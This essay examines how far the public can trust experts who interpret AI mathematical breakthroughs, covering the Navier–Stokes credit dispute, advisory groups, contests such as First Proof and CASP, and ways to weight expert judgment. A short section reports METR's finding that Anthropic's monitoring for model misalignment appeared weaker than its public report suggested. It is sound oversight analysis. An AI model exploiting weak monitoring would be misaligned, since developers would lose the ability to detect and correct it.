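Ono's most striking claim is difficult to interpret. He said he gave the model a problem that experts would recognize as an open question in number theory, and that it produced a correct solution in about ten minutes. But participants were supposed to write problems they could already solve. If Ono knew the answer, the question was open only in the sense that nobody had published a solution. If he didn't, it is unclear how he knew so quickly that the model was right. He also described the problem much more modestly, as "a good Ph.D.-level problem". The problems were secret, so readers couldn't check which description was more accurate.

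The accounts of the mood differ too. The magazine's subheading described the world's leading mathematicians as "stunned". He told the Financial Times that he was "not saying we felt existentially threatened", but that there was a general feeling of awe. The group found ten problems that the model could not solve, and both men worried that people would trust its answers too readily because they were all worded so confidently.

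### Experts who take jobs at AI companies

Ono later took leave from his university and moved to Silicon Valley to become the founding mathematician of Axiom Math. His former student Carina Hong runs the start-up, which builds AI for proving theorems. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), he says he asked himself whether he would serve science better by writing 20 more papers for the few people in his field. He said "I'm not doing this for the money", according to VnExpress' *Who is Carina Hong, the 24-year-old Stanford dropout*, and there is no reason to doubt him. But curiosity and loyalty to a former student can also make people attached to a project.

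It would be unfair to treat what Ken Ono said in Berkeley as advertising for a job he took later. But he now helps measure his own employer's product, since his duties at Axiom include designing problems and setting benchmarks for its system, according to VnExpress' *Legendary US mathematician Ken Ono*.

In Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), Ono says Axiom's system has sometimes taken an open problem and produced a complete formal proof by itself in roughly 24 hours. Five journals have accepted papers based on the company's proofs, according to the article. Journal referees can judge whether a theorem is worth publishing, and Lean can check the proof, but the claim that the system worked by itself rests on the company's account.

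Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine people who wrote about the unit distance proof, won a Fields Medal in the same month that he announced his move to OpenAI. Readers may wonder whether he was already considering the move when he wrote his essay. That doesn't matter for the proof, since mathematicians who stayed at their universities reached the same verdict, but it could affect how much weight readers give his view that AI systems may have an edge over people, which nobody could check in the same way.

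AI companies want to hire people who understand both research mathematics and AI, and those people would also make the best independent interpreters. Each time a company hires one, the public loses an independent judge. The mathematicians who remain outside may know less about current models, or may have stayed outside because they dislike the companies, so their opinions are not a random sample either.

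### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026 nearly everybody who was well placed to judge a major result had a stake in it. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity u and pressure p of a fluid change over time:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here ν is the fluid's viscosity and f is an external force, and the second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. Setting ν to zero gives the simpler Euler equations. The question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. The force has to be smooth, because one that isn't could easily cause blowup.

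Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Madrid, developed a way to build blowup from infinitely many well-behaved layers. By 2023 the method worked for a version of the Euler equations, but only with a rough force. Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge set out to make the force smooth. They used Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a Lean-verified proof for the Euler equations by 22 August, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. They planned to spend some weeks making the proof readable.

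On 1 September OpenAI staff heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes what followed. Nearly 100 agents (copies of the model working together) first took about 50 hours to solve the Euler problem with no external force. OpenAI then moved more agents to the full Navier–Stokes problem, and on 5 September a group of about 10,000 found a proof with a smooth force. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

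OpenAI contacted the pair the next day. Buckmaster spoke to OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, and the conversation went badly. Just before midnight on 7 September, Buckmaster published the pair's results with a statement about OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI announced its own proof about 12 hours later.

The two sides agree on a fair amount. OpenAI accepts that it started because of the rumours and that the pair solved the forced Euler problem first. Both sides say that OpenAI offered to let the pair publish first, and to have Buckmaster write up its Navier–Stokes proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, which had not verified either version of the private conversations, and Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quote the statements on which they disagree:

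| | Buckmaster | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. | Bubeck never asked to remove Alpöge from his own work. He thought an Anthropic employee should not write up OpenAI's proof. |
| Career remark | Bubeck threatened Buckmaster's career. | Bubeck asked why anyone would risk a career over unfounded accusations. He apologised for the wording and says he withdrew it at once. |
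| Human help | Bubeck claimed "very little human input", which turned out to be untrue. | The team had no research-level knowledge of fluid dynamics, so could not contribute to the mathematics. |
| The pair's drafts | Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the drafts they put into Codex, and got no answer. | Nobody looked at their work. OpenAI "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. |

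Outsiders can partly resolve the disagreement about human help. OpenAI says its staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, moved agents to the most promising problem, and used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. This is a lot of management, even if none of it required knowledge of fluids. Buckmaster and Bubeck could both be sincere, because they may have meant different things by "input".

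Bubeck told reporters that OpenAI's Euler proof used completely different methods from the pair's, but its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar approach, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Buckmaster found this suspicious because hardly anyone else was trying to solve the problem with a smooth force. But Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their approach, the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and two of the four official versions of the problem allow a force. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that the model had learned from the pair's drafts. Buckmaster wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data and was not accusing anyone.

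To settle this, someone would need to know what kind of account the pair had, how they had set it up, and what went into the model's training. The account and its settings matter because, according to its help pages, OpenAI may train models on what individuals type into ChatGPT and Codex unless they opt out. OpenAI has most of these records, and a better expert on fluids could not work out the answer by studying the two proofs for longer.

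Neutral judges of who deserves credit are also hard to find. Buckmaster and Alpöge knew the method well but were competing with OpenAI. Bubeck worked for OpenAI and, by his own account, his team did not know the field. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa knew it best, but the larger the part their ideas played, the more credit they would get. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem and had less to gain than the others, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

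Even Tao first heard about the work from one side. In a post that night, he called the pair's result "a remarkable achievement" and said Buckmaster had kindly explained some of the key ideas over the phone. He added that "external events" had unfortunately forced the pair to publish early, and referred readers to Buckmaster's statement. OpenAI had not yet published its account. Tao could judge the mathematics himself, and Lean had checked it, but he had to rely on Buckmaster for an account of the events.

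The rivalry also left other experts with less information to work with. Buckmaster apologised that one of the papers could "only be described as AI slop". The day after OpenAI's announcement, the blog Computational Complexity observed that mathematicians were now using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form anyone could follow. Some anonymous commenters on the blog said they no longer trusted OpenAI with their ideas, and one urged researchers to stop sharing ideas with proprietary models immediately. Researchers who take that advice will be more independent of the companies, but they will soon know less about what the companies' models can do.

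On 11 September the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its process for assigning credit was "deliberately unhurried". The institute has the advantage of not having to meet a same-day deadline.

### Evidence from medicine and tobacco

Medical researchers have studied the effects of sponsorship for decades. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the research network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by drug and medical device makers with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the treatment worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of the other studies reached favourable conclusions, about two thirds of the sponsored ones would.

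Companies' preference for funding promising treatments may again explain part of this. It would not so easily explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies were only 0.83 times as likely as those of other studies to agree with the studies' own results. The data seem sound but generously interpreted. If the same thing happens in AI, the greater concern would be experts overstating what correct proofs show, rather than vouching for false ones.

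The comparison is loose because a drug company may pay for an entire trial and employ some of its authors, while a mathematician who comments on a proof may get only an early look at it. There seems to be no comparable study of experts who comment on AI, so the size of any effect is unknown.

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how a few eminent scientists helped delay action on several dangers. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, ran a programme through which the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds gave $45 million to medical research. He and a handful of other physicists later disputed the evidence on subjects such as acid rain and global warming. They were not specialists in these subjects, but they were famous, and journalists who wanted to report both sides often gave them as much attention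 as the specialists. Oreskes and Conway think the physicists' main motive was hostility to government regulation rather than money.

An AI company announcing a proof is in a very different position from a tobacco company hiding a danger. But the tobacco industry's history shows that an interested party can gain from doubt as well as enthusiasm, and that a list of an expert's payments may leave out the strongest motive.

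### Should readers discount insiders?

A simple argument says that they should. Access creates dependence, dependence creates bias, and so the public should discount what insiders say.

Access creates dependence only if the expert wants more of it and the company can refuse. Anybody can download OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, so a mathematician doesn't need the company's permission to study it. The Berkeley participants didn't need special access either, because they were testing a model that the public could already use. The nine mathematicians who saw the unit distance proof early were at more risk of becoming dependent, since OpenAI decides who gets early access next time.

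The medical evidence supports the claim that dependence leads to bias on average, but it can't show that a particular expert is biased. Some insiders have a record that suggests they aren't. Thomas Bloom, for example, publicly embarrassed OpenAI in October 2025, and the company still consulted him the following spring.

The usual reply, that people without access cannot judge, is true of some questions. An expert who refuses all contact with a company will not learn how many problems it tried or how it trained the model. But experts with access can become dependent on the company and often still don't know the answers. OpenAI, for example, showed the nine mathematicians only an edited version of the model's reasoning.

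How much readers should discount an insider's statement depends on the claim. If Lean has checked a proof, it hardly matters who vouches for it. An insider's view of a theorem's importance deserves a modest discount, because other specialists can read the theorem and disagree. The discount should be largest for an insider's claim that the model worked alone or rarely failed, when nobody else can see the records. Insiders' statements that are unwelcome to the company need no discount and probably deserve extra attention.

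### Should readers discount critics?

The same argument applies to critics. Mathematicians have spent decades learning to prove theorems, so they depend on other people continuing to value that skill. If dependence creates bias, the public should discount their claims that AI's achievements are minor. Critics can give the same reply, that only mathematicians can judge.

Four days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argued in *After Math*, a guest post on Tao's blog, that OpenAI had produced an answer but not yet a solution. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which mathematicians can understand and build on. In their view, a solution must be both, and it was not clear that OpenAI's was intelligible. They also deny that mathematics consists only of solving problems.

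The standard applied by people who study human mathematics is older than the result, which counts against a cynic's suspicion that they changed it to preserve a role for humans. They cite a well-known 1994 essay by the mathematician William Thurston, who argued that the point of proofs is human understanding. They also quote the Clay institute's explanation that a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem would give "not only certitude, but also understanding". They apply the standard to humans as well as machines, and criticise Thurston for announcing a great insight without a complete proof.

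Their conclusion is still too strong. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by using a computer to check far more cases than anyone could by hand. Many mathematicians disliked the proof and wished for one they could understand, but they stopped calling the problem open. By that standard, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The philosophers still have a good argument that mathematicians should want something more.

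## Groups that already assess AI claims for others

The Clay institute could take its time because it had written its rules long before any AI company had a proof to announce. Most interpreters have no such rules. When a reporter calls, they must decide for themselves what to disclose, whom to consult and how long to think. Several groups now do parts of this work in a more organized way:

- The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) advises AI companies on how to release mathematical results.
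- First Proof gives AI systems research problems whose answers nobody has published.
- CASP is a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins.
- METR, a non-profit in California, tests AI systems and reviews companies' claims about their safety.
- The International AI Safety Report summarizes research for governments.

Nobody has to follow the advice of any of these groups or accept their conclusions. In other respects they differ a good deal:

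| | Who chooses the members? | Who pays? | What can they see? | What may they publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGMAI | OpenAI approached some, who invited the others | Members are unpaid; a research institute provides support | Whatever a company shows them | Anything that isn't confidential |
| First Proof | The organizers chose themselves | The organizers gave their own problems | The finished proofs | Everything |
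| CASP | The organizers, who invite outside assessors | Mostly US public research grants | Every prediction and the laboratory's answer | All the scores |
| METR | METR hires its own staff | Mostly donors | The company's report and some material withheld from the public | Its conclusions, but not the withheld material |
| International AI Safety Report | Britain appointed the chair; governments nominate advisers | The British government | Mostly published research | Its findings, without policy recommendations |

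### An advisory board that became independent

On 21 September 2026, about two weeks after announcing its Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI said the same internal model had solved more than 100 other long-standing problems. In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company says it began training the model on 28 August and that the pace of progress surprised its mathematicians. It had not yet released the new proofs and wanted advice on how to release them.

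OpenAI had already asked several mathematicians about setting up an advisory board. They declined and organized their own group, according to Melanie Matchett Wood, who had assessed the unit distance proof in May. "We didn't want to have any special relationship with OpenAI," she said in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026). AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a slightly friendlier account, saying that the mathematicians chose independence "in agreement with OpenAI" and then invited others to join.

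The nine members are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Tim Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Wood. The Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton where De Lellis and Witten work, hosts the group. Members accept no payment. AGMAI promises to publish its recommendations and to advise any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics.

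Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that only the nine members take part in their conversations, and that the institute provides their computing, legal and communications support. The members have signed nothing that limits what they say in public or whom they consult, "besides the obvious confidentiality requirements". Hairer does not say what OpenAI has shown the group in confidence, so a reader can't tell how important that exception is, or whether the members know anything about the model that other mathematicians don't.

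These arrangements deal well with payment and fairly well with access, but less well with selection, because OpenAI chose whom to approach first and those people helped choose the rest. A company that approaches moderate mathematicians will probably end up with a moderate group, even if it never speaks to half the members, so Hairer's point that OpenAI did not contact all nine does not remove the problem. The same few people also turn up often. Wood and Gowers had both already assessed a proof at OpenAI's request, though this does not show that either is biased (Wood's essay in May was among the more critical).

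### Why Hairer joined

Hairer, a Fields medallist who works in Lausanne and London, gives four reasons for joining:

- AI companies have been releasing important results with "abject levels of scholarship". If mathematicians refuse to explain how to do better, they can hardly complain.
- AI has already changed mathematical research, so ignoring the companies on principle makes no sense.
- If mathematicians turned OpenAI down without even talking to it, the company could easily portray them as out-of-touch luddites.
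- He had signed a declaration calling on AI companies to address these problems, and it would be hypocritical to avoid the first chance to help.

He also concedes that the nine are not a representative sample of mathematicians, whose views vary widely, and that anything they recommend will upset a sizeable part of the profession. The companies, he says, can ignore the group's advice and will try to spin its statements, and their publicity departments are much larger than anything the group could put together.

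Jerome Buzzi, in the first comment under Hairer's post, wondered what use the advice would be. He wrote that the companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians to help them meet academic standards if they had been "interested in the slightest". This is a good objection to the idea that OpenAI did not know how to cite earlier papers. But a public recommendation is useful even to people who doubt the company's motives, because they can compare it with what the company does next.

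### The recommendations of 29 September

On the day the group was announced, it published an online form asking mathematicians what a responsible release would look like, and it received over 600 replies. Eight days later it published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (AGMAI, 2026), and it says "a clear plurality of respondents" supported the recommendations. A plurality can be well under half if people give many different answers, and people who fill in a form within a week probably care more about the issue than most. The survey is still much better evidence of what mathematicians want than nine people's guesses would be.

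Before making any recommendations, the members ask AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outside scientists can't use. They then explain what a company should do if it has results from such tests anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a proof, they should take responsibility for it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it in the usual way. Most of the detailed recommendations concern proofs that nobody understands yet.

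OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week later and said in OpenAI's announcement that it had drawn on the group's advice. Here is how the release compares with the main recommendations:

| What the group asked for | What OpenAI did on 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on closed models | Used "an internal frontier model" and said it was important to continue |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Published both for ten results |
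| Give the time taken and estimated cost for each result | Estimated computing use, with an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Provide formal proofs as far as possible | Provided complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results and promised more |
| Explain how it chose the problems | Did not explain this, according to Henry Wilton |
| Say how many problems of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve | Published statistics on how many problems it had tried |
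| Credit related work and write clearly | Promised better citations and explanations in future releases |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Fund efforts to understand the proofs, with existing non-profits deciding how to spend the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and other programmes, with details to follow |

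The 42% figure comes from a count by Leech and colleagues, who also estimated the average computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. This tenfold range shows why the group asked for the actual cost.

The ten sets of prompts and summaries cover less than 3% of the 372 results. If OpenAI picked them because they were interesting, they could be very different from the rest. The count of attempted problems is more informative because it covers the whole release. It implies about 3,600 failures. But the group had asked about problems "of comparable difficulty", and the total doesn't show whether the model failed mostly on famous problems or easy ones.

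The group had pointed out that language models make it easy to improve a first draft, and said that companies should do this rather than leave it to mathematicians. It had anticipated the objection, which OpenAI could raise, that a week was too short to rewrite hundreds of papers. Dana Moshkovitz's experience with the Unique Games paper suggests that OpenAI had not done enough to improve its drafts. In texts that Aaronson published, she complained of "lots of name dropping of previous work" and called the citations "often irrelevant and confusing".

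In August OpenAI announced ten results without saying how many problems it had tried. The group asked for that number, and OpenAI gave it in October. The group may well deserve some credit, but others had been making the same complaint, and OpenAI might have published the figure anyway. The company took the advice that made its release look better but rejected the advice to stop using internal models, which would have prevented the release. Hairer had warned that roughly this might happen.

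AGMAI can get interpreters the information they need, such as the prompts and the failures, but it doesn't check proofs or say how capable a model is. A reader who hears that OpenAI consulted Witten and Gowers could easily assume they had endorsed the results, and OpenAI would benefit from this mistake without saying anything false.

### Who may speak for mathematics?

The declaration that Hairer mentions, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", came out on 11 September, signed by 25 Fields medallists. Tao (2026) says it grew out of a week of discussions among them. He regretted that there was no time for the kind of consultation that preceded the Leiden Declaration in June, but the medallists thought the matter too urgent to wait.

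*25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告：AI与数学正在出现“严重错位”* (2026), a report from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, summarizes the signatories' argument at length. Mathematicians treat famous open problems as landmarks because solving one has usually required a new insight, method or concept, so the number of solved problems was a reasonable proxy for progress in understanding. AI companies now use the same problems as benchmarks and train systems to be increasingly good at solving them. A company can therefore collect true-or-false answers very quickly without producing the understanding that used to come with them. The signatories also complain that hasty announcements leave no time to credit earlier work, which raises questions of plagiarism, and they worry about students, who learn to do research by working on problems.

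If the signatories are right, a solved problem may no longer be a sign of deep insight, and people should be careful about treating it as one. The signatories still accept that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". This concession is unusually good testimony because it comes from 25 eminent people who have reason to wish it were false. A reader who saw only the title of Howlett's article, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, would probably not have guessed that they had made it.

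The declaration had over 7,000 signatures within a week and nearly 8,000 by 22 September, but a petition counts only the people who agree with it. Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, wrote a blog post about why he had not signed. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) links to the post and prints a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. Nguyen agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has changed before. He gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen's employer has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the example is fair. AGMAI includes both Hairer, who signed, and Gowers, who didn't, so its members at least do not all think alike.

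The Association for Human Mathematics takes a harder line. It announced itself the day after the declaration, in *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026), and aims to protect mathematics "from the jaws of AI companies". Anyone can join for free. Members publicly promise not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated text, and they may also promise not to use AI in their core mathematical work. The promise not to work for AI companies removes one possible source of bias, but the one against publishing AI-generated text will probably deter people who have found AI useful.

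On 7 October the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) condemned OpenAI's release as "a demonstration of power", rejected the claim that it advances mathematics, and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Scott Aaronson replied two days later that AHM's members speak for themselves and not for mathematicians as a whole. AHM itself claims to represent only mathematicians who share its values, but its name makes this easy for a hurried reporter to miss.

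Aaronson also attacked the position that nobody should spoil mathematicians' fun by solving their problems with AI. He said its supporters give no reason why holding back would benefit the public rather than mathematicians' careers, and that nobody could enforce such restraint once everyone with a subscription has a similar model. These are strong arguments against a general ban, but they are weaker against AGMAI's narrower request, which concerns models that only the company can use. Outside mathematicians cannot repeat a result from such a model or find out how often it fails, and the public has an interest in their being able to do both. Aaronson himself thinks mathematicians should press the companies to behave better.

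The two sides also gave conflicting accounts of AGMAI's advice. Aaronson wrote that OpenAI had released the results on the recommendation of "its advisory group", while the Association accused the company of ignoring the group's "central premise". Each was partly right. The group began by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on closed models, and OpenAI had disregarded that request. But the group's first principle is that a company with significant results should release them responsibly, as soon as possible, and OpenAI had followed at least part of the advice on releasing results. The group was never OpenAI's, however. Its members had turned down the original invitation because they did not want to be the company's group.

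Experts need competence, but not the right to speak for their field, to say that a proof is correct or that an idea is old. The Lean community, for example, did not have to be elected to certify the Riemann proof. But a group that tells companies what mathematicians want is making a claim about thousands of people, which mathematical skill cannot establish. That claim needs support from something like a survey of a random sample of mathematicians or a body that they elect.

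A professional society is closer to this. The American Mathematical Society has a group on AI. According to *Advisory Group on Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical Community*, the society's president decides the group's size, and its members serve for two years. The society's members elect the president, so they have some indirect control over the group. But many mathematicians live outside America, and elected committees are rarely quick.

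Another solution is to let everyone speak for themselves. Proofs and Prompts did this when it collected reactions to the October release. Tim Santens, for instance, admitted he had thought of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis as "complete science fiction". The editors left out affiliations and career stages to show that mathematicians were all in this together, but outsiders need that information to tell a leading specialist from a first-year graduate student.

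Wood set a good example by acknowledging the limits of her expertise. When The Harvard Crimson asked her about wider restrictions on the AI industry, she said she was "not expert enough" to speak about AI systems in general.

### First Proof

Two members of AGMAI, Hairer and Srivastava, had earlier helped organize First Proof. Eleven mathematicians contributed ten questions from their own research that they had already solved but whose answers they had not published. In early February 2026 they posted the questions with encrypted answers, and Quanta Magazine reports that entrants had a week to get their AI models to solve the questions. The encryption kept the answers secret and allowed the organizers to prove later that they had known the answers all along and hadn't altered them.

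The method avoids several problems with company announcements. The organizers set the same ten questions for everyone in advance, as in a benchmark. No paper contained the answers, so a system could not succeed by finding an old solution, as GPT-5 had with the Erdős problems in October 2025. However, ten questions is a small sample, and the mathematicians picked ones with fairly short proofs from their own work, so the results do not show how well AI does on research in general.

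The organizers asked for proofs that met the usual standards of a mathematics journal and involved no human contribution to the mathematics. They did not formally grade the first round. When the week was over, they published their own proofs, and other mathematicians read the attempts and argued about them. OpenAI at first thought that six of its ten solutions were probably correct, but later accepted that one of them was probably wrong. Google DeepMind's system produced six apparently correct solutions, one of which was disputed.

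People also disagreed about how much help OpenAI's model had received. OpenAI said its staff had not suggested any ideas for the proofs. But they had asked the model to expand some arguments after hearing from experts, and for some questions they had picked the best of several attempts. They had also passed text back and forth between the model and ChatGPT, which checked and tidied it. This help falls short of solving a problem for the model, but it takes mathematical judgement to know which argument needs expanding and which attempt is best. Judging a proof can be most of the work when the model also produces plausible nonsense. Google DeepMind said its system had worked without human intervention, which makes its six solutions better evidence of what a system can do alone.

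First Proof's organizers could see only the finished proofs, so they had to take both companies' word for how the proofs were produced. To settle such disputes, they would need to run the models themselves or watch the companies do it. A company is unlikely to allow this for an unreleased model, and the unreleased models did best.

In the second round, in June, the best model again solved six of ten questions. The questions were different from February's and could easily have been harder, so the equal scores do not show that AI had made no progress.

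### CASP and AlphaFold

Biologists had been running contests with hidden answers for decades. In 1994 John Moult and other researchers started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, to find out how well anyone could predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids alone. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, and working out that shape in a laboratory can take years.

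CASP takes place every two years. Laboratories that have worked out a protein's shape, or are about to, give the organizers its sequence and keep the shape secret. Contestants submit predicted shapes by a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the shapes the laboratories found, without knowing who made which prediction.

One of the main scores is the global distance test. A computer lays the predicted shape over the real one as closely as it can, and works out what percentage of the amino acids are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom). The score is the average of the four percentages:

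GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

If 60% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 83.75. Moult considered a score of around 90 comparable to laboratory methods, which also make small errors.

In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4, far ahead of around 100 other groups. Its median score on the hardest proteins was 87. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, had especially convincing evidence that it worked. His laboratory had spent about ten years trying to work out the shape of one protein from its experimental data, and with AlphaFold's prediction it took half an hour. Nobody knew the shape beforehand, so it could not have been leaked to DeepMind.

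A biologist who knew nothing about AI could trust AlphaFold's result on the day it was announced, because DeepMind had not chosen the proteins or the scoring method and could not hide its failures. This was true even though DeepMind had released few details of how AlphaFold worked and did not publish its full method and code until the following July.

CASP tested only whether AlphaFold could predict a protein's final shape, though many headlines said that AI had solved the protein folding problem. The contest did not test whether anyone now understood how a protein gets into that shape, or whether the predictions would lead to new drugs. People still needed experts to explain what the result meant for those questions, but the experts could at least start from agreed facts about how accurate the system was, including where it had failed.

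CASP's method is hard to copy for the most famous mathematical problems, such as the Hodge conjecture, because nobody has a solution to keep hidden. First Proof shows that the method can work for smaller questions, but the supply of suitable questions is limited because each one needs a mathematician who has already solved it and is willing to delay publishing.

### METR and the evidence that the public could not see

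Some claims depend on records that a company will not publish. In October 2026 METR reviewed one such claim, Anthropic's statement that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. (A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend.) METR published its conclusions in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

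METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. It thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do so much harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk is low but rejected much of the argument for it. A newspaper could accurately report that METR agreed with Anthropic, but this would badly mislead its readers, because the reason the risk is low affects whether it will stay low. It may stay low as models improve if the safeguards are good, but if it is low only because the models are limited, the conclusion becomes less reliable with each more capable model.

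METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. It couldn't publish them, but it said they had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers could not have learned this from the public version, so they have to trust METR about it, as a layperson trusts a mathematician who has read a proof. METR's statement is more credible because it was unwelcome to Anthropic, which had granted the access.

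Anthropic still controls what METR sees under this arrangement. If it had withheld worse examples from METR as well, METR might not have known. AGMAI could do something similar for mathematics if OpenAI showed it all the prompts and failures in confidence. Its members could then at least say whether the ten published examples were typical.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report comes closest to having an audience that asked for it, because governments commissioned it at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. About 100 experts contribute. A panel nominated by more than 30 countries and several international organizations comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide the final contents.

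A panel of government nominees has more standing to advise governments than nine mathematicians who invited one another. The writers also avoid recommending policies, so officials who dislike regulation have less reason to suspect that the evidence was chosen to support it. The disadvantage is that readers learn what research has found about a danger but not what the people who know most about it would do.

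The report is also slow to cover new results. The writers finished the first full edition in early December 2024, and about two weeks later OpenAI announced o3. Bengio had to add a note that the new model had done much better than its predecessors on several difficult tests. The second edition came out in February 2026, before the unit distance proof in May, the Navier–Stokes proof in September and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. Shorter updates between editions help a little, but a group that has to consult more than 30 countries can't comment on a proof the next day, so an official who wanted to know that week what the Riemann proof meant would still have had to call a mathematician.

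## How an evaluation body could build a trusted expert panel

An official in that position would probably have called one of a dozen or so well-known mathematicians. An evaluation body could give officials a better option by setting up a standing panel that answers such questions in public. People sometimes trust an institution without knowing who its members are. Biologists believed the AlphaFold result because they trusted CASP's procedure, and few needed to know who the assessors were. But CASP had been running for 26 years by then, and its assessors could always check predictions against laboratory results. A new panel on AI milestones would have no track record, and many of its questions would have no known answer to check against.

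The panel could still produce the kinds of evidence that Goldman recommends to a novice, such as a track record, known interests, and agreement among people who judged independently. Other fields have tried ways to produce each of these.

### Weighting experts by a test

In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), Roger Cooke, a risk analyst then at Delft University of Technology, proposed giving experts a test. Most committees instead count every member's opinion equally or quietly defer to the most eminent member. Neither works well if some members are much better judges than others and eminence is a poor guide to which ones are.

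Each expert answers ten or more test questions alongside the real ones. The organisers know the answers to the test questions, or soon will, and the experts don't. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, and should think there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the low figure, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one and a 95% chance that it lies below the high one. The truth should therefore fall into the four resulting intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If those expected shares are p₁ to p₄, the actual shares are s₁ to s₄, and there are N questions, Cooke calculates:

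2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

This is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would get a figure at least this large by chance. Experts also get an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Cooke multiplies the two scores to get a weight, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a threshold.

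Suppose that two experts each answer 20 questions. For the first, the true answer falls outside the range from low to high four times, twice on each side, and the other 16 split evenly around the middle figure. A perfectly calibrated expert would expect only two misses, but four is common enough that the calibration score is still 0.62. The second expert misses ten times, five on each side, and scores 0.00014. This expert probably gave narrower ranges, which might double or triple the weight, but poor calibration cuts it by a factor of more than 4,000, so experts can't gain influence just by sounding sure of themselves.

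Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 studies in *Cross-validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). They calculated the weights from 80% of the test questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Weighting did better than a simple average in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two were equally good. The weighted forecasts were about twice as informative but somewhat less well calibrated, so their advantage depends on valuing informativeness as well as calibration. Cooke has a stake in his own method, and the decision analyst Robert Clemen had found little advantage in an earlier set of studies (*Comment on Cooke's classical method*, 2008).

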